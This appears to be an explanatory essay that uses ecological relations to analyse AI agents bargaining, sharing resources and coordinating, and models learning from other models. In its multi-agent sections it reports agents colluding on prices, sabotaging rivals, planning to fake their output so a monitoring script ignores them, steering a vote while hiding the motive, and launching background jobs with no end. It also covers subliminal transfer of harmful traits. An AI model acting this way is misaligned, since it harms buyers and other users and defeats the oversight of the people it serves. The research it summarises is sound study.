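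A partner that expects the extorter to respond can also refuse to cooperate, accepting 1 point per round for a while to try to get the extorter to lower its factor. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with little. If the extorter's strategy is fixed, the partner only loses points by refusing. A very high factor also gives the partner little reason to cooperate. As the factor grows, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33, but the partner's approaches the 1 point it would get by refusing.

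Extortion counts as mutualism in the sign table because both players do better than under mutual defection. It is also exploitation, because if the extorter switched to full cooperation, it would lose 0.73 points a round and its partner would gain 1.09. To tell whether a relation is exploitative, we therefore need to know how the two sides divide the gain as well as the signs.

### Generous players in a population

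Extortion will not necessarily spread, even though an extorter never scores less than its partner. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied populations of many players who meet one another and copy strategies that score well. They identified generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. When a generous player meets an opponent, either both get the full cooperative payoff or the generous player gets less than the opponent.

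For an illustration, take the extorter with a factor of 3 and a generous strategy whose opponent falls 0.6 points short of 3 for every point that the generous player falls short. Solving the two equations together gives these scores:

| | Against a generous player | Against an extorter |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player's score | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Extorter's score | 2.00 | 1.00 |

When an extorter plays a generous player, the extorter scores 2.00 points and the generous player scores 1.33. But a generous player scores more against either kind of opponent than an extorter would, so generosity spreads in a large population. Extorters do badly there because they score only 1 point against each other. In a population of one extorter and one generous player, the two play only each other, so the extorter comes out ahead.

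Stewart and Plotkin got the same result with slightly different payoffs. Their simulated populations of 100 players evolved from extortion to generosity. In runs that allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also found that coercive strategies evolve into less coercive ones.

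Buying agents and selling agents are separate populations, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion has much better prospects between separate populations than within one. Extorters in the same population never meet, so they avoid the score of 1.00 they would get against each other, and they can push the other population towards full cooperation. The paper suggests that host species could use extortion against organisms living inside them.

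In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly when many opponents were hostile. The models wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, and Payne and Alloui-Cros found that reasoning about the opponent and the number of rounds left contributed to the decisions. This is some evidence that the exploitation was deliberate, but it comes from 2025 models playing a game that their training text probably discusses at length.

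### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Bargaining gives each side a simple baseline, which is what it has without a deal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to \$20 for a lamp and its owner would accept as little as \$10. The surplus is the \$10 between these limits. At a price of \$18, the seller gets \$8 of the surplus and the buyer gets \$2. The deal is mutualistic because both are better off than without it, but a better bargaining agent could have saved the buyer money.

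In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Each agent had \$100 to spend and made deals without consulting the person it represented. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead.

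For the same item, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was \$12. In one case a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for \$38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for \$65. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices or sales.

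People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Anthropic cautions that the participants were volunteers from one company, and that the price gaps may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

Project Deal compared two models from one developer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew the demand for the goods. When both models came from the same developer, the stronger one usually got the larger share of the surplus. Swapping the roles of OpenAI's stronger and weaker models changed the split by about 17 percentage points. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9 per cent of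 the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2 per cent.

That advantage did not carry over to pairs from different developers. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other developers' top models, while Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent as a seller and 67 per cent as a buyer. Each prompt also stated how much value the agent lost by waiting another round, and differences in this stated loss accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. An operator could therefore get worse terms using a strong model with a badly chosen prompt than using a weaker model with a good one.

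Some contracts left one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. Negotiations between the weakest models ended in such a contract 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. One such contract is too brief to count as parasitism, but if a buyer renewed it every month, the relationship would be parasitic, with the buyer as host. Liang and Xu did not include the automatic profit checks that companies could add, so these figures describe the models rather than complete purchasing systems.

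Two other studies measured the gap in different ways:

- Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real consumer products. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the largest and smallest average discounts that it got from different sellers were 14.9 per cent apart. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the choice of buyer made a difference of only 2.6 per cent. Some buyers also exceeded their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost.
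- *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 kept 44 to 50 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 42 to 48 per cent. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17 per cent when it could pay least, rising to 30 per cent when it could pay most.

A lopsided deal can arise because the loser gives value away, even if the winner isn't trying to exploit it. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models tended to concede more from strong positions than from weak ones. When *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave sellers information about what buyers valued, the buyers' results improved and the sellers' got slightly worse, because the sellers used the information to accommodate the buyers without asking for anything in return. In cases like these, the losing agent's operator needs a better bargainer more than protection from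 the other side.

### Shared resources

When more than two agents interact, each one's gain may depend on a resource they all share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests this with a lake of fish, a pasture and a river shared by factories. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run has five agents, all using the same model.

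In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents draw from a shared pool that holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately names the amount it will take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each from a full pool every round, because the remaining 50 double to 100. The next table shows three cases, assuming that the agents share the last units equally.

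| Each agent takes | Pool at the start of rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Each agent's total over 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 96 |
| 10 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40, 0 | 32 |

If every agent takes a fifth more than the sustainable 10 units per round, each loses almost three quarters of its harvest. If four agents keep to 10 and one takes 20, the pool collapses just as fast, and the greedy agent gets at most 60 units instead of 120. Both cases are failures to coordinate that hurt everyone. The greedy agent can profit by exploiting the others only if they hold back to compensate. If they cut their harvests to 9, for example, it can take 14 in every round and finish with 168 units, while each of them gets 108.

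*Cooperate or Collapse* found that only the most powerful models of 2024 ever kept the resource going, and even the best survived in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was essential to their success. The experimenters also tried telling agents in the prompt how much everyone could take before next month's supply would shrink, in case the agents were failing to work out the long-term effects themselves.

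More recent models also fail under some conditions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. In each run, four copies of one model managed electricity for four users who shared an energy reserve. By day, each agent could store surplus power for itself or add it to the reserve. At night, it could draw on the reserve or reduce its user's demand. Like a fish population, the reserve refilled fastest when it was about half full.

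All three models preserved the reserve when users' total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate, but overused it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent higher. At 20 per cent, the agents requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum refill rate over the first 12 rounds, depending on the model. The reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents later had more trouble meeting their own users' demand.

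Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what ideal players would have done. Even players that cared only about their own supply would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The agents behaved more like players that gave the future much less weight. This was a failure to coordinate, since every agent ended up worse off than it needed to be and there is no evidence that any of them gained from it. However, the agents could not talk to one another, so the result does not show what they would do with communication, the means of cooperation that had mattered most in GovSim.

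### Many copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested groups of agents in a wider range of tasks. All the agents ran on Anthropic's own models, so the experiments cannot show how Claude agents would treat agents from other companies, or how other companies' models would behave in the same tasks.

The clearest success came from a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to check one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code. The results below are for Claude Mythos Preview, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

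| Method | Vulnerabilities found | Tokens used | Tokens per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |
| independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |

The group seems to have been three times as efficient as the independent agents, but roughly half of its findings came from outside the core directories where those agents were supposed to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. Each method found vulnerabilities that the other missed, and only 12 were found by both. A group using Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

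The agents in the group built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, which may well have been mutualism. But unlike the independent agents, they had both a forum and the freedom to choose where to search. A removal test would take away only the forum, leaving 45 agents free to search wherever they liked.

Cooperation was harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Many proposals conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. The sign table would class this as competition. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed far more changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files and so hardly affected the others. Only agents using Sonnet 5 both shared files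 and completed most of their changes. Giving the agents set roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference, and every version of the game was bad.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing rays of light. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

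In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. If two copies always make the same choice, they get 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, and neither can get 5 while the other gets 0. Similarity therefore keeps copies from exploiting one another in this game, but a bad choice hurts all of them at once.

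The most extreme example was a queue for jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. As in the energy experiment, all the agents lost and would have done better with fewer requests.

### Sellers that agree on prices

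Similar agents can also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where they sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards the wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

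Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. Equal prices alone do not prove this, because sellers in full competition would all charge the wholesale cost. The evidence would be how far the matched price stays above that cost, and Anthropic does not report the price levels. The agents clearly colluded when they had the private channel, and the relation between the sellers there is mutualism at the buyers' expense.

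### Whom to believe

An agent that believes whatever others report is easy to exploit. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, the share of correct decisions fell to 62 per cent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 per cent for Mythos 5. The lying scout was not a parasite, because it gained nothing by lying, but the experiment does measure how vulnerable an agent would be to one.

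A second experiment tested the opposite mistake. Anthropic gave four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice, and gave each agent private facts that pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Each model played 400 of these games. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while those using other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

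Here the agents failed to pool what they knew and all lost as a result, though none exploited another. Greater suspicion would protect an agent from the lying scout but also make it more likely to dismiss a colleague who has a decisive fact. Anthropic observes that people handle this tradeoff with arrangements such as reputation, which agents don't yet have.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's last experiment gave three copies of a model tasks that could not all succeed. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language on a machine that all three could control. Each started with no information that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

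Whichever model they used, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. Plans like this show that the agents meant to deceive and obstruct, but the conflict began because each agent misunderstood what the others were doing. Any of them could have stopped and asked a person which language to use.

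Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, sometimes after one of them locked the others out, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in a file and asked for a person to intervene. Mythos Preview often locked other agents out before resolving the conflict, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating.

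Even when one agent won by force, it was competing with the others rather than parasitizing them. A parasite benefits from its host, but the winner would have finished sooner without the other agents.

Some truces still left room for exploitation. In several runs, three Mythos 5 agents ended a conflict that was hurting all of them by agreeing to test their versions of the program and keep the best one. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed measures that looked neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and noted that it should not appear to be choosing them for that reason. The other two accepted the result and gave up their tasks.

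### A conversation with no end

Two agents can also both lose when they cooperate exactly as someone asked. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make six agents fail. One test was whether a person who did not own the agents could trap them in an endless loop.

The first attempts had mixed results. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until they stopped changing, and Ash stopped after a few minutes. When the researcher changed the task so that each check altered a file, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In a third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, which mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code for comparison. Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes and ended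 the exchange.

For the fourth attempt, the researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, designing a protocol for coordinating agents and writing it up as a reusable skill.

Both agents did badly by the measure of their owners' tasks, since each spent its owner's resources on work the owner had not requested. They were mutualists if the measure is how much they were used, like the shopkeeper and manager that talked all night in Project Vend. Neither agent exploited the other, and they coordinated well. The person who started the exchange caused the owners' losses, and the instructions gave the agents no reason to stop.

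Token use was low, at fewer than 7,000 a day. But Flux had also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash, and that job had no end date either.

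## What happens when models learn from other models' output?

When a model trains on another model's output, its weights change, which usually doesn't happen when agents bargain with or sabotage one another. This training can pass on skills, errors and even preferences that nobody meant to teach.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student learns some of the teacher's abilities. The student is usually smaller and so cheaper to run. A developer collects prompts, runs the teacher on them, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

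Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the term in 2015. In their version, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the student's. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and the teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. A student that gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent has a loss of 0.60. The loss is lowest, at 0.38, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

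Customers of a commercial model often get only text, so they would have to ask the question many times to learn that Sydney is the most likely mistake. They learn more from a reasoning trace, which contains the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers, but many developers now hide these traces or show only a summary. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training, according to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

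### Who gains and who pays

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The company owns both models and gains from the arrangement. The teacher model doesn't improve, and if benefit is measured by use, it may lose, because customers can switch to the cheaper student.

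When a rival distils a model without permission, the owner's loss depends on how much the student model cuts into its sales. Suppose the rival pays \$20,000 for a million answers that cost the owner \$12,000 to produce, so the owner makes \$8,000. If the student later reduces the owner's other profits by more than that, the owner would have been better off without the sale. When this happens repeatedly over several generations of models, the relationship is parasitic. If the rival pays with stolen cards, the cardholders or their banks lose money too.

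A trained student model keeps working if its teacher disappears, so its dependence on the teacher is not obligate. But its developer may need to collect new outputs to keep up. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax to collect its models' outputs, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### The complaints of 2026

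In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Bloomberg, carried in the Taipei Times, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the campaigns also broke its terms of service.

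Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusation to seven Chinese developers and gives much larger numbers. The last column below shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges claimed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
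| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Anthropic gives no totals for the other two. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models.

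Some of the alleged conduct went beyond distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It accuses DeepSeek of similar forwarding. If so, customers who thought they were using one company's model were sending data, including passwords and internal documents, to another company.

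OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the end of September, describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during spikes on two days in July, though the attempts did not necessarily succeed. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Caixin Global (2026) describes a joint report in which the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

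### How strong is the evidence?

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claims about that model, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. The September reports came later but have not settled the matter. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for attributing the attack to people linked to Moonshot.

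Others object to the complaint itself. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang (2026) that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, appeared in Chinese state media, and Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, compared the complaint with Anthropic's own \$1.5 billion settlement with authors over its use of their books. The comparison raises the question of whether Anthropic is consistent, but it isn't evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

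Some support comes from outside the companies. The Stack covered a paper by eight researchers whose findings suggested that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models. The paper also implicated a Zhipu model.

Even if every count is correct, the number of exchanges does not show how much the student models improved. Only the accused companies could run a removal test on their own models. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That finding makes a large benefit plausible, but it doesn't measure how much Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen gained.

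The owners' losses are also hard to estimate. Anthropic emphasises harm to third parties, because students acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. It reports that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology even if the collected exchanges contain little about them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals, so independent tests of this claim would be valuable.

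### Defences that move the problem

Anthropic says that as it made reasoning traces harder to obtain, the developers it accuses tried new ways to get them, and it changed its defences again. This fits the definition of co-evolution, although people on both sides choose many of the changes.

In October, Anthropic said new measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent (The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*). The same article cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the companies towards OpenAI. That article also cautions that nobody has published technical records to support the claims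 about Astra, and that similar outputs alone do not prove distillation. By late November, Moonshot had reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

If these reports are right, a defence at one laboratory works partly by diverting distillation to others, much as a parasite may switch hosts when one becomes resistant. A 90 per cent fall at Anthropic therefore doesn't mean that distillation has fallen by as much overall.

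### Model collapse

A student model usually learns from a stronger teacher. When each generation of models instead learns from the previous generation's output, without fresh data, the resulting loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse.

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is enough to produce it. Draw 100 numbers from a distribution with variance 1, fit a normal distribution to them, draw the next 100 numbers from the fit, and repeat. The standard fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean. Since the sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, the fit underestimates the variance by 1 per cent on average. After $g$ generations,

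$$E[\sigma_g^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^g \sigma_0^2,$$

which is about 37 per cent of the original variance when $g = 100$. A typical run does worse and keeps only about 13 per cent, because a few runs that stay wide pull up the average. The centre also drifts, typically by around 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Correcting the 1 per cent bias would keep the average variance at 1, but the typical run would still shrink to about 36 per cent, because chance errors multiply from one generation to the next.

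Rare items can vanish. A word that makes up 1 per cent of a text has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words. A model that learned only from that sample could not recover the word, and neither could its successors.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reported the first prominent result on language models. The researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a tenth of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

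### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in reply, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers normally keep old data when new data arrives, and that doing so prevents the collapse.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose we add each new batch of 100 numbers to the earlier ones and fit the next curve to all of them. In generation $g$, the newest batch is only $1/g$ of the data, and the expected variance is multiplied by $1 - 1/(100g^2)$ instead of 0.99. These losses shrink so quickly that they total less than 2 per cent over any number of generations.

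| Generation | Expected variance, old data replaced | Expected variance, old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations with replacement, but with accumulation it never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models, image models and models of molecules.

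Researchers have since argued over which conditions are realistic and what counts as collapse. Keeping all the data means training on an ever larger dataset. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested a middle case, where all the data accumulates but each generation trains on a fixed-size sample. Performance got worse slowly, without the explosive decline seen under replacement. In the more pessimistic *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) show that even a very small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

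These results are compatible because the papers define collapse differently. A model whose error levels off has avoided collapse under Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, but not under Dohmatob and colleagues'. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that several of the most alarming scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions.

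The best-supported conclusion is that replacing all human data with model output is harmful but easy to avoid, while the harm from mixing the two depends on the quality of the mixture and how developers select from it. Anthropic's finding that distillation brings large gains fits this view, because developers choose a strong teacher when distilling and can throw out bad answers.

Keeping old data does not solve the whole problem, however. A developer with an archive of web text from before chatbots became common can protect itself, but a newcomer has to collect text from a web that already contains much generated material. The archive also contains nothing about later events. Everyone who trains on the web therefore depends on others to keep publishing accurate new text and to label what models wrote. Each publisher of unlabelled generated text saves effort but makes the web less useful to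 everyone who trains on it, much as one agent that overfishes a shared lake leaves less for the others.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Filtering a teacher model's answers does not always remove what a developer wants to keep out. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, and trained a second copy of the same model on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the word "owl" did not appear in the training data.

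Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also led it to give malicious answers on other subjects. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for students of a normal teacher.

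The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the models that developers train further. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did not pick up the preference when trained on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, but they reportedly began training from the same initial weights.

A short calculation explains why a shared start matters. Let both models begin with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given input, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. When the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output, its weights change by $\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

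$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and normally moves partly in the same direction, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the student starts from different weights, the two models have different $J$ and this guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only small steps, but the experiments suggest that the effect persists with longer training.

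A rival that distils Claude into its own model probably won't pick up Claude's hidden traits from unrelated data, but a company that distils one version of its model into another with the same base might transfer hidden traits this way. The risk is therefore greater for distillation within a company, which is permitted, and for families of models built on one published base. A developer can reduce it by using a teacher with a different base or by checking the teacher's behaviour before collecting data from it.

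### Judges that favour their own students

Developers also use models to grade other models, since paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3, then had the same large models judge the students against each other. The judges tended to prefer their own students. The bias also appeared when the judge was a relative of the model that had trained the student, such as when one was descended from the other.

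The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so the bias is hard to detect from the judge's side and seems not to depend on recognition. It was stronger on subjective questions, where a judge has more room to reward a familiar style.

Suppose two students are equally good, and each one's teacher, acting as judge, picks its own student in 60 per cent of comparisons. If a leaderboard uses only GPT-4o as judge, GPT-4o's student wins 60 to 40. Adding the other teacher as a second judge brings each student's average win rate to 50 per cent, but only because the two biases are equal. A judge unrelated to either student, or tests with answers that a program can check, would be safer.

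Preference leakage could be worse when the judge's scores also serve as training rewards. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for this purpose, and that Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. A student trained this way may learn what Claude scores highly as well as how to do the task, so a later evaluation by Claude could overstate the student's ability.

### Where the harm falls

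The sign table classifies these relations by their effects on the source and the learner, but some of the largest effects are on things that neither owns.

| Relation | Source | Learner | Shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted distillation | owner gains; the teacher may lose use | gains | little direct effect |
| Unauthorised distillation | loses if lost sales exceed fees | gains | little direct effect |
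| Training only on the previous generation's output | unaffected | loses | web text gets worse if the output is published unlabelled |
| Subliminal transfer of a harmful trait | unaffected | loses | affected if others reuse the data |
| Preference leakage | unaffected, or chosen more often as a teacher | gains in score, not in ability | rankings become less reliable |

Only unauthorised distillation resembles parasitism on the source, and even there the size of the source's loss is unproven. In model collapse and harmful subliminal transfer, the learner is harmed while the source gains nothing, a relationship ecologists call amensalism. There is therefore no incentive to exploit the learner, and the learner's developer is the one with a reason to check the data.

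## How do deployed AI systems come to depend on one another?

A distilled model can still be used after its teacher is gone, but most deployed software is less self-contained. A program that displays photographs may rely on other people's code to compress them, and that code relies on still other code. Ecologists studied these networks of dependencies in ordinary software before anyone mapped them for AI models.

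### Packages that need other packages

Debian is a free operating system whose developers distribute software in packages. One package depends on another if it works only when the other is installed, and two packages conflict if they cannot be installed on the same computer. Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin (2011), in *Evolution of a modular software network*, mapped both relations in Debian's first ten major releases. Across those releases, the system grew from 448 packages to 28,245, and the average number of dependencies per package rose from 1.2 to 3.6. A few packages had a huge number of dependents, and new packages mostly depended on those few.

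The packages formed modules, groups with many dependencies inside them and few between them. The share of conflicts inside modules rose from half to about three quarters. Fortuna and colleagues think modules stop a failure in one package from spreading through the system. To test how modules affect a user, they simulated installing packages in random order. The share that could be installed fell from 96 per cent in the early releases to 71 per cent in the latest, as conflicts multiplied. When they rewired the dependencies to break up the modules, even fewer packages could be installed in almost every release. But modularity rose fastest in the early releases, and this benefit became large only in the last three, so it can't fully explain why modularity rose.

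Fortuna and colleagues compare a software package's dependency on another package to a predator's need for prey. Commensalism seems a closer analogy, because a package doesn't use up the code it relies on. The dependence is one-sided, and the developer of a popular package may not know who relies on it.

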